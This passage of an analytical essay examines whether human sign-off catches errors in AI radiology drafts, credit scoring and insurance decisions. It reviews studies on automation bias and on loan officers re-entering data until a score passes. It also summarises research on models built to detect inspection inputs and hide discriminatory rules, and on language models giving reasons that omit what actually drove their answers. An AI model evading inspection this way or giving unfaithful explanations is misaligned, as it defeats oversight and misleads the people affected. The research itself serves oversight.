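*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues) describes a system that Northwestern Medicine, a US hospital group, used on real patients from November 2023. When an X-ray is complete, a server collects the image, an earlier image for comparison and basic details such as the reason for the examination. An AI model turns these into a draft report, typically within three seconds. The draft appears in the software radiologists already use for dictation. The radiologist compares it with the image, edits it and signs the result, which goes into the patient's record. The system logs the draft, the final report and the time taken.

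The model also receives the name of the radiologist who will read the image. Because it was trained on the hospital group's past reports, the name could help it imitate that radiologist's style, and perhaps leave out what they usually leave out. The radiologist might find a wrong draft easier to approve if it is written in their own phrasing, though the study did not test this.

Radiologists still changed much of the text, typically adding, removing or replacing 31 words for every 100 in a draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays. With that much editing, they could not have been signing drafts wholesale without reading them. But many of the edits may have concerned wording, and a radiologist can reword a sentence without checking it against the image.

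In the US, companies can't yet sell most software that drafts radiology reports directly from images. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reports that as of June the FDA had authorised none of the leading tools. Radiologists were nevertheless using some of them in research studies that ethics boards had approved. In July, the FDA cleared a narrower product, breast-ultrasound software that finds and describes lesions and writes a report for the radiologist to review (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026).

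Three companies have received "breakthrough" designations from the FDA, which give a developer more contact with the agency, flexibility in designing trials and priority review. Cognita received one in March 2026. Aidoc (2026) announced its own in June, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced Harrison.ai's in November. Aidoc and Harrison.ai both state that the FDA has not cleared or approved their products. Harrison.ai adds that only 16% of devices with the designation have ever been authorised for sale.

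The FDA's designation for Aidoc also covers only four life-threatening findings, while the tool Reuter (2026) describes in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* is meant to draft text on more than 100. Older radiology software usually looks for one condition, so a company can test it on scans with and without that condition. A drafting model can mention thousands of findings, each with a location, a size and a comparison with earlier scans. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every one would be "infeasible". The radiologist's review has to catch any errors in the findings that nobody tests separately.

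### Time saved and errors signed

At Northwestern, drafts saved time without a visible loss of quality. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using an AI draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier without one. The average time per report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, which raises the hourly rate from about 19 reports to 22. Other radiologists then rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. Their ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly for clinical accuracy (p = 0.41) or writing quality (p = 0.06). Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports that began as drafts and 16 of the earlier ones.

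Corrections are a weak test because somebody has to discover a mistake before anyone can correct it. The blinded ratings are better evidence, but 400 reports in each group are too few to reveal a change in rare, serious misses. If these doubled from 1% to 2%, the raters would find about eight instead of four, which could easily be chance. The study was not randomised. It also compared finished reports, so it doesn't show what share of wrong drafts radiologists signed.

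In a separate test, which ran in the background without alerting anyone, the system flagged a large pneumothorax (air that has escaped around the lung and can make it collapse) in a patient whom the emergency department had sent home. A preliminary reading had missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. The system flagged 24 of the 33 cases that needed urgent attention, but a case counted only if the radiologist's final report mentioned it, so the figures exclude any that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

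Other early results are similar. The same group reported that AI drafts for CT scans saved 5.7 minutes per report with no difference in later corrections, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists' reports had an average quality score of 4.36 when they worked from AI drafts and 4.12 when they worked alone. Unlike a process that requires only one signature, this one had a senior radiologist revise every report before anyone used it.

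A more direct test is to plant errors in the drafts. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, gave one radiologist and two trainees 20 chest CT scans. They read some with a standard template for a normal scan and others with a draft that GPT-4 had written from the original report. GPT-4 had also inserted one to three errors into half of the drafts. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with the drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.38 clinically significant errors per report with the template and 0.27 with the drafts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

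Those averages amount to about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. About 15 of the 30 drafted reports would have started with at least one planted error, so the readers probably removed many of them, unless a lot were too minor to count. But Acosta and colleagues do not report how many planted errors survived, which is needed to calculate false approvals, and three readers were too few to measure it precisely. Four of the seven authors work for a radiology AI company.

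The software in this pilot highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct, so an invented tumour would stand out. If a tumour had been deleted, the reader would see the standard wording for healthy lungs, with no highlight. Omissions would therefore be harder to notice, as they were for the AI reviewers of psychology papers.

Radiologists may also relax as they get used to drafts. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists interpreted 756 chest X-rays with help from a research model. During the experiment, the share of drafts they approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. Because all the drafts came from one model, improvement in the AI is a less likely explanation than it was for the reviewers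 of AI-written code. The researchers cautioned that the extra approvals did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. Some of the increase may mean that the radiologists stopped making unnecessary edits.

### Careful readers are hard to charm

In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists approve whatever reads well, using X-rays of 478 emergency patients who had a CT scan the same day. Three chest radiologists rated reports from five AI models and from the hospital's own radiologists, without knowing who or what had written them. "Acceptable" in the table means usable as written or after minor changes.

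| Source of report | Clearly written | Acceptable | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 78.1% | 74.3% | 13.9% |
| AIRead | 82.9% | 84.5% | 5.3% |
| MedGemma | 69.7% | 71.4% | 16.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 78.4% | 65.6% | 24.5% |
| MedVersa | 88.4% | 63.7% | 25.9% |
| Lingshu | 88.0% | 41.1% | 43.0% |

Lingshu's reports were among the clearest, but they mentioned none of the nine pneumothoraxes, and raters accepted them least often. Across all six sources, acceptance falls steadily as serious misses rise. This supports the objection that approvability and correctness usually go together. However, the same people gave both ratings, with the image in front of them and no patients waiting. A radiologist who spends 20 seconds on each X-ray may be more easily swayed by clear writing.

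Even these raters could judge a report only by what the X-ray showed. AIRead's reports were rated the most acceptable, but they mentioned a nodule or mass in only 41 of the 112 cases where a CT scan found one. Some of these nodules and masses would have been invisible on any X-ray. Training a model on whether people looking at the X-ray accept its reports would not reward finding the ones they overlooked, but training it on CT results would. Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, is one of the affiliations listed on the study.

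### When the AI misses the cancer

The strongest evidence that radiologists follow incorrect AI output comes from mammography, where the software marks suspicious areas instead of drafting text. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an experiment that Chen, Taib and colleagues published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system that failed to mark 14 cancers. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

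Eye tracking showed that when the AI had missed a cancer, the readers fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. AuntMinnie also reports that their fixations in these cases shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, although Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attributes that change to the AI's false alarms. These changes are small compared with the fall in detection. The readers may have missed some cancers because they searched less, but in other cases they may have looked at the right spot and taken the lack of an AI mark as a sign that it was harmless.

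The readers sometimes overruled the AI. The set also included 14 healthy women whose images the AI had marked as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with AI and only 21% without it. The system displayed marks with scores from 10 to 100, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried. The harm therefore came mainly from cancers the AI did not mark. Chen's team recommends that suppliers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can often dismiss a false alarm.

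The fall may be smaller in a clinic. The readers had little experience with AI, always worked without it first, and used one supplier's product. The AI also missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, a far higher share than would be acceptable in a screening tool. The experimenters needed that many misses to measure the effect, but in practice the harm depends on how often the AI misses a cancer.

Suppose the AI misses a share *m* of cancers and readers become 32 percentage points less likely to find those. If its marks make readers *g* points more likely to find the rest, AI improves detection overall when

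(1 − *m*)*g* > 32*m*.

If the AI misses 10% of cancers, radiologists' detection rate for the cancers it marks has to rise by about 3.6 percentage points to offset their lower detection rate for the ones it misses. If it misses 35%, as in the experiment, the gain has to exceed 17 points. AI can therefore increase the total number of cancers found while making radiologists worse at finding the ones it misses.

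A large Swedish trial suggests that the overall balance can be favourable. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

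These later cancers make the trial much more informative than a count of corrected reports, because a tumour that both the AI and the radiologist miss counts against them if it causes symptoms a year later. But the trial tested a whole screening procedure, in which the AI also helped decide which mammograms needed two readers. It doesn't show how radiologists behaved when the AI was wrong, and it didn't involve drafted reports.

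### What drafting models learn from

All of this evidence concerns reviewers. Selection for drafts that win approval depends on whether suppliers train their drafting models on radiologists' approvals, edits or preferences, as Cursor trains its code-completion model on programmers' decisions.

Published research mostly uses a different target, the report that a radiologist wrote for the same image. *CheXalign* (2024) tunes models on pairs of better and worse reports, ranked by automatic comparison with the radiologist's report instead of by human preference. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) also labels its pairs by comparison with an existing report. Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025), in *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, build their pairs by random sampling, again without human preferences. *Scaling medical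 imaging report generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward that combines scores from fixed rules, other models and a language model.

Methods like these avoid rewarding a draft for getting past a busy person, but they can still teach a model to leave out what radiologists leave out. In the study by Lim and colleagues, 75 patients had an enlarged heart on CT, and the hospital radiologists' reports mentioned it in only 16 of them. The AI models mentioned it in at least 52. Training a model to match those radiologists would make it report enlarged hearts less often, which may be right if the radiologists considered the enlargement unimportant, but not if they overlooked it.

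*CRIMSON* (2026) is an automatic score for radiology reports. Three chest radiologists rated pairs of reports on 100 cases, and CRIMSON matched their preferences better than the other scores tested. A developer could use such a score as a reward when training a model. But the radiologists were judging correctness against a reference report, which is a better basis for training than whether somebody signed.

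The closest evidence on training with edits comes from hospital notes. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient visits for which a commercial AI drafted a note and a clinician edited it. They estimate that in over 45% of the edited notes, the clinician added something that the AI's inputs did not support. These additions may well be true, since a clinician can know about a conversation or test result that the AI never received. But a model trained on them learns to supply details it cannot know.

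Real edits are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues used a language model to simulate edits to 5,821 hospital summaries, guided by summaries from real clinicians. They then trained three models on the simulated edits. All three models' summaries became closer to the clinicians' in what they covered but less faithful to the patients' records. One model's score for medical content shared with the clinicians' summaries rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while its accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten patients and judged those from the model without this training better supported in eight cases.

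The summaries seem to have become easier to approve at the expense of correctness, because they came to resemble what clinicians sign while containing more content that nobody could trace to the records. However, the experiment did not measure whether clinicians would approve them. The researchers also found a fairly simple remedy, which was to remove the unsupported edits before training. The models then kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

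Clinicians correct only the errors they notice, so even with that filter, a model trained on their edits would learn the rest as if they were correct. A code-completion model learns subtle mistakes in the same way when busy programmers accept them. Training on edits would therefore select for reports that get approved, even if the supplier did not count approvals.

### What suppliers advertise and what buyers avoid

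Suppliers advertise how readily radiologists accept AI drafts. Radiology Partners (2025), a large US radiology practice, bought Cognita in November 2025 and announced "high acceptance among radiologists", citing that 87–98% of AI-generated results required "one or fewer clinically significant edits". A draft therefore counts towards that figure even if the radiologist had to correct one clinically significant mistake. In the same announcement, the company also claimed up to 52% higher detection rates and up to a fourfold reduction in significant errors, so acceptance is one selling point among several.

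Researchers use similar measures, and a buyer who sees only these can miss important differences in quality. In an evaluation of the model *CXR-LLaVA*, radiologists rated 51.3% of its reports acceptable without revision, close to the 54.0% for the original human reports. But they rated 33 of the model's 150 reports unacceptable, compared with 18 of the human ones.

The radiologist who signs a report and the doctor who reads it can also want different things. Rad AI, which sells software that writes the concluding part of a report, compared conclusions customised to a radiologist's style with generic AI ones. Radiologists clearly preferred the customised version. Cancer specialists, who receive the reports and act on them, preferred it only slightly, and that difference could have been due to chance. Customisation may save editing time and do no harm, but the supplier is promoting a feature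 that matters more to the radiologist who signs the report than to the doctor who treats the patient.

Other suppliers emphasise accuracy. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, the company's drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, on average across 14 important findings. The company also claims a 49% reduction in reporting time. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) introduce an earlier Harrison.ai model in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* and say that such systems should ideally give evidence for their conclusions and confidence scores that match how often they are right.

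The data for training on signatures exist. Northwestern's system stores each draft beside the final report, and Radiology Partners owns both a drafting company and a practice with thousands of radiologists. Imaging Technology News (2026) describes that practice's use of the company's reporting software as a setting in which to "refine and expand the platform", which could mean anything from training on edits to making small fixes to the interface. None of these papers and announcements documents a supplier training a radiology product on users' approvals or edits, so selection through training remains unproven in radiology.

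Selection through purchasing has somewhat better support. Palmer reports that many radiology tools have failed because they raised too many alerts, which radiologists then had to check. Buyers notice the time lost to false alarms immediately, but they may not learn of a missed finding for years, if ever. In the mammography experiment, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, so a product that marks less would probably look more efficient. However, the absence of marks also led readers to overlook cancers.

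If hospitals reject products that raise too many false alarms, the market could favour products whose errors radiologists are worst at catching, even if no supplier trains on approvals. This is an inference from two separate pieces of evidence. Reducing false alarms also helps patients, because it gives radiologists more time for the rest of their work. To show that these purchasing decisions do harm, someone would have to compare the number of findings missed by the products hospitals keep with the number missed by those they drop.

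### The legal cost of disagreeing

Malpractice law gives radiologists a reason to agree with the software. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 mock jurors considered claims against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the case of a missed brain bleed, 72.9% found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too.

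Suppose an AI flags a bleed and the radiologist thinks there is a 1% chance that it is right. Suppose also that one in five missed bleeds reaches a jury, and that losing costs $1 million. With a 72.9% chance of losing, rejecting the flag has an expected legal cost of 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.729 × $1 million, or about $1,460. If the AI had flagged nothing, ignoring the same faint shadow would have an expected cost of $1,000. Accepting the flag costs the radiologist almost nothing, although the patient may have to undergo another scan.

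Radiologists who respond to this incentive will approve more false alarms, and a supplier that counts approvals will record each one as a success. They face less legal risk when they agree with a draft that leaves something out, because their own mistake looks more reasonable if the AI missed it too. A cautious practice might also prefer software that flags less, since every flag a radiologist rejects may leave a record that could be used in a lawsuit. The experiment did not test that preference, and its mock jurors, who read a short description, may decide differently from a real jury that has heard expert witnesses.

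The gap narrowed when Bernstein's team told the jurors how often the AI was wrong. Error rates can therefore help radiologists defend their decisions as well as judge drafts. A radiologist who can show that most of a system's flags are false has a better defence for rejecting one, and so is freer to use their own judgement. If a supplier is vague about its error rates, its users have more reason to agree with the AI.

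In another mock-juror experiment, from 2026, about 75% of participants found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice. But a second reading uses up some of the time that a draft saves, and a practice that bought the software to get through more scans may not allow it.

Part of the liability could instead move to the supplier. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that liability should fall on those best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm. For an error that reviewers rarely catch, that would often be the company that built the system. The company now profits from false approvals, and under this policy it would also have to pay for some of them.

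### Certifying software that needs no signature

In September 2026 the German company Vara obtained European certification for software that can report normal mammograms without radiologist review. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to specify and justify how much clinical evidence is appropriate for the product's purpose and risks, and an independent certification body assesses the case. The regulation sets no maximum share of cancers that such a product may miss, so the evidence required depends a good deal on the manufacturer's argument and the assessor's rigour.

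Removing the radiologist's review changes which evidence is relevant. A company that sells drafts can report how radiologists perform with them, and a good radiologist will make up for some of the software's mistakes. If the software clears mammograms alone, the relevant figure is how many of the women it clears turn out to have cancer, and a radiologist's acceptance of its drafts is no substitute for that figure.

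Measuring how often the software clears women who have cancer takes a very large study. If 60 of every 10,000 women screened had cancer, and the software cleared 6,000 of the 10,000 while missing 2% of the cancers, about one in every 5,000 women it cleared would have cancer. A study of 10,000 women might find one such case or none, which is too few to estimate the rate. Researchers would need to follow hundreds of thousands of women until their next screening to estimate it well.

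Certification allows a company to market software for a stated purpose, but it doesn't remove the Euratom directive's requirement that a practitioner take responsibility for evaluating the image. A clinic may still need a named person to take responsibility for mammograms that no radiologist has seen. That person could not vouch for each image and would have to rely on the software's measured miss rate, much as the person who certifies a batch of medicine relies on laboratory tests.

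## Credit decisions with a loan officer in charge

Radiologists sign reports because hospital and payment rules require it. Lenders have a different reason to involve a person. A loan officer's involvement can take a decision outside the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions, though this is less certain if the lender relies heavily on a credit score, which estimates how likely someone is to repay.

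### When a score is already a decision

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

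The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score could itself be a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The GDPR prohibits such a decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

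The Court was closing a gap. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally lacks the information to explain it.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering banks whose staff take part in credit decisions but follow the score nearly every time. This is an interpretation, because the judgment doesn't describe what any bank employee did, but it fits the Court's reasoning, which was based on how far the outcome depended on the score.

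Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank. The score probably still counts as an automated decision if a loan officer reads every file and refuses 990 of them, but probably not if the officer grants 300 loans after looking at payslips and savings. The Court set no threshold between these cases. A lender that wants to avoid the restriction therefore has a reason to employ someone who sometimes disagrees with the score.

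Instead of adding an officer, a lender can lawfully rely on one of the exceptions and automate the decision openly. If the exception is contract or consent, the lender must let the applicant obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

German lenders often reserve human judgement for unclear cases. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an interview study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes a traffic-light system. Software approves green applications and rejects red ones, and a risk analyst decides the yellow ones. The employee who meets the customer rarely has authority over clear cases. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker agreed to process the application manually. Most of these systems follow fixed if-then rules, and some employees told the researchers they didn't know whether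 theirs used rules or AI.

### A right to a person after the refusal

Article 18 of the European Union's newer consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the decision. The applicant can demand a clear explanation, give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant about the automated processing and how to contest the result. The preamble adds that the lender does not have to grant credit after a review.

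Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, but not all were ready. Finland's new duties for lenders took effect that day, according to Demokraatti's *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt* (2026). In October, Brussels gave Spain two months to adapt its law, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026).

This right differs from a required sign-off because the refusal takes effect without anyone's approval, and a person reviews it only if the applicant asks. If a lender wrongly refuses 50 people and ten request a review, even a perfect reviewer leaves 40 errors in place. People who receive loans they can't afford are even less likely to ask for one, although preventing such loans is one of the directive's aims. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, also doubts that the safeguards will help consumers much.

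In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or tell them how to get them. Software may make the whole decision, so this duty gives a lender no reason to add a human reviewer. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), addressed lenders whose algorithms are too complex to yield specific reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but this did not change the duty, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

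### Professionals follow a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in lending and hiring. They first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As a stand-in for job performance, each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay the lender.

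The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" one used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" one had access to neither. Then 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

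The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. In one example, one applicant got two pluses for being male and the other got two minuses for being female.

Participants were equally willing to follow either AI, but they didn't follow either closely. They chose the applicant whom the AI rated two grades higher only about 55% of the time. Even so, the advice changed their choices. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

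The incentives explain part of this. Most participants would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had, and they lost nothing by discriminating. A bank employee also has to consider discrimination law. The experiment shows what reviewers do when their pay depends only on performance, so it may overstate the problem in a well-run bank.

Interviews with 13 participants suggest that the employer's priorities matter too. The interviewees saw themselves as representing the company and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. They volunteered from a much larger group, so their answers help explain the result but can't show how common such attitudes are.

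Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants as averse to algorithms, not biased towards automation. They also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. But these preferences affected their choices no more with an AI than without one.

Nobody had trained either AI to win approval, so this is evidence about reviewers, not about selection. But a supplier that tried both versions and counted how often professionals followed each one would see no difference, so the acceptance data would give it no reason to remove the discrimination.

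### Changing the inputs until the loan passes

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined 242,011 consumer loan applications to a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers earned money by getting applications approved. An officer entered the customer's details, and a scoring model gave a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The officer could not override a rejection but could change the details and request a new score. On average, officers requested 1.83 scores per application.

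The bank paid officers a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on defaults. It ranked them against each other at least weekly. Its official records kept only the last attempt, and officers were mostly unaware that a separate system stored every attempt.

In one case, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000, and the officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The model rated the application 12, one notch too poor. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing 11. The officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

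On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 without changing its officers' targets, and the extra attempts shifted to the new cut-off. Applications that first scored 12 had previously passed but now failed, and officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts on them than before.

Repeated attempts could simply mean that officers were correcting typing errors. Berg and colleagues therefore compared how many borrowers defaulted within a year.

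| Loans | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All, before January 2009 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| All, from January 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Rated 14, the cut-off before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| Rated 11, the cut-off from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The gap was statistically significant only at the cut-off in force at the time, where an extra attempt could get a rejected application approved and earn the officer a bonus. The first rating predicted defaults, but the later change did not, as it should have if officers were making honest corrections. Defaults were also higher when officers made their attempts in quick succession and when they reduced a customer's debts or expenses. Officers needed documents to add income, but could remove a debt by leaving it out. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020),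 estimates that the incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

In this study, people sought approval from a model, which reverses the roles in a required sign-off. The effect of repeated attempts still carries over when the submitter gains from approval and the approver sees only what is submitted. Suppose a reviewer approves a certain wrong draft 20% of the time. If a system could submit three versions and the reviewer judged each independently, at least one would pass about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The tendency to leave out debts also matches a weakness of reviewers elsewhere, who find omissions harder to spot than false statements.

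Other features of the loan case don't carry over so easily. The scoring model gave an instant answer at a fixed cut-off and had no memory of earlier attempts. A human reviewer may remember that the debts were listed as €23,000 five minutes earlier and ask why the figure has dropped. The loan officers also acted deliberately, whereas training can select for omissions without anyone intending it.

### A second approval that halves defaults

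The strongest evidence against distrusting sign-off in general also comes from a bank. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank from 2008 to 2011. Loan officers, again paid by volume, could grant safer loans themselves but needed a risk manager's approval for riskier ones. This requirement more than halved defaults within two years of the loan's start.

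The bank sent riskier loans for review, so comparing reviewed loans with unreviewed ones would be misleading. Berg instead used the bank's sharp thresholds for review, which depended partly on the applicant's rating, from 1 (best) to 12 (worst), and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. From May 2009, if the loan was between 90% and 100% of the home's value, an applicant rated 6 needed a review but one rated 5 did not. Applicants rated 6 should have defaulted more often, but 2.54% of them defaulted, compared with 4.36% of those rated 5. Before the rule changed, there was no such drop in defaults between ratings 5 and 6.

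Berg also compared the loans that the new rule affected with those it didn't, before and after May 2009. The odds of default fell by almost 60% for the affected loans relative to the others. Some officers changed an application's details to avoid the review, as the consumer loan officers had done to pass the score. Berg used the original entries to correct for this, which reduced the estimated effect from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

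The risk managers achieved this while approving about 80% of the applications they saw. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants would default if they all got loans, and that the default rate among the 800 approved is half as high, at 2.5%. Then 20 of the approved borrowers default, and the other 30 defaulters are among the 200 rejected applicants. The reviewers approve 82% of the good applicants and 40% of the bad ones, so their approval is moderately informative, being about twice as likely for a good applicant as for a bad one. They also reject 170 people who would have repaid, although the 15% default rate among the rejected would probably have made lending to that group unprofitable.

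This calculation assumes that the whole improvement came from rejections. Officers may also have prepared applications more carefully, or dropped weak ones, because they knew someone else would review them.

The risk managers' reviews were probably informative for several reasons. The bank paid risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible for excessive defaults, so they gained nothing from an approval that went wrong. They received the income statement and the home's valuation as well as the officer's figures. In one example, a risk manager rejected an application for an old house because nobody had budgeted for the obvious repairs. The officer had an incentive to overlook that cost, but the reviewer could notice it from the documents. Only 11% of applications needed review, so risk managers had more time for each than if they had been required to review them all.

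Berg attributes the result mainly to the opposing incentives. The effect was no larger for inexperienced loan officers, which counts against the idea that risk managers simply knew more. But the study did not vary the reviewers' pay or the documents they saw, so it shows that the arrangement as a whole worked but can't separate these explanations.

This lending case is a counterexample to the claim that a sign-off must fail when the person submitting the work profits from approval. It applies less to AI drafts, because a bad loan is eventually revealed by a default, while a precedent omitted from a draft may never be discovered. The loan officers also had no machine that could learn from thousands of decisions which applications a particular risk manager would approve.

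### Reasons that are plausible but not true

The EU's right to an explanation and the American duty to give reasons both assume that a lender can say why its software refused someone. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that someone in her position is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, as Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reports.

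A language model can write a letter explaining a loan refusal in seconds, and a loan officer can approve it. Suppose the letter gives high debts as the reason. The officer checks the file, sees that the debts are high and signs. But the scoring model might have rejected the applicant because of their postcode. The letter would then be right about the debts but wrong about why the loan was refused, and the officer couldn't detect the error by reading the file.

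American guidance has addressed a simpler version of this problem. The CFPB provides sample forms with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. According to DSNews, a 2023 CFPB circular said that lenders using AI cannot rely on these forms when none of the listed reasons is accurate. The reason a lender gives must therefore be true, however convincing a reader finds it.

Researchers have shown that software can pass inspection by giving false reasons. LIME, the technique behind the grades in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, alters an applicant's details many times and measures how the model's answer changes. These altered applicants often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues used this difference to build models that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule when they detected an altered case. In a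 test on German credit records, the explanations could hide the model's use of gender. Because the researchers designed the deception, it shows what a dishonest supplier could do but is not evidence that lenders' systems do this now.

In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani showed people familiar with bail decisions different explanations of a model that used race and gender. Participants were much more willing to trust the model when the explanation mentioned only acceptable factors that were correlated with race and gender.

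Language models can also give false reasons without anyone designing them to. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. Two models then chose A more often, including when it was wrong, and gave reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, and the experiment did not involve credit. The risk for a lender is greater in one respect, because a language model that writes refusal letters for a separate scoring model may have no access to that model's workings.

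If a supplier chose its letter-writing system by how often loan officers approved the letters, it would reward reasons that fit the applicant's file, whether or not they led to the score. True explanations would at least give applicants something to contest, but they would not be enough to prevent bad decisions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw that the AI took gender into account and followed it anyway.

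A lender can check a stated reason by changing the relevant figure and running the scoring model again. If the refusal letter cites debts of €20,000, the lender can enter €5,000 instead. If the result changes to an approval, debt mattered. If it doesn't, the reason may be false, or the applicant may have had two problems that were each enough for a refusal, which the lender can only detect by changing both.

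## Insurance denials and prescribing alerts where the supplier gains from approval

In American healthcare, a company can earn money directly from a clinician's approval. Only a clinician can prescribe an opioid. Medicare pays private insurers more for patients whose doctors have documented serious conditions. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Practice Fusion, Kaiser Permanente and Cigna each had a financial interest in one of these decisions. None of the cases involves generative AI, and most of the software just matched codes, scores or key words against fixed rules. But investigators and journalists obtained internal emails, contracts and spreadsheets that show what the companies wanted from the reviewers, and such evidence is rare for newer systems.

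### An alert paid for by an opioid maker

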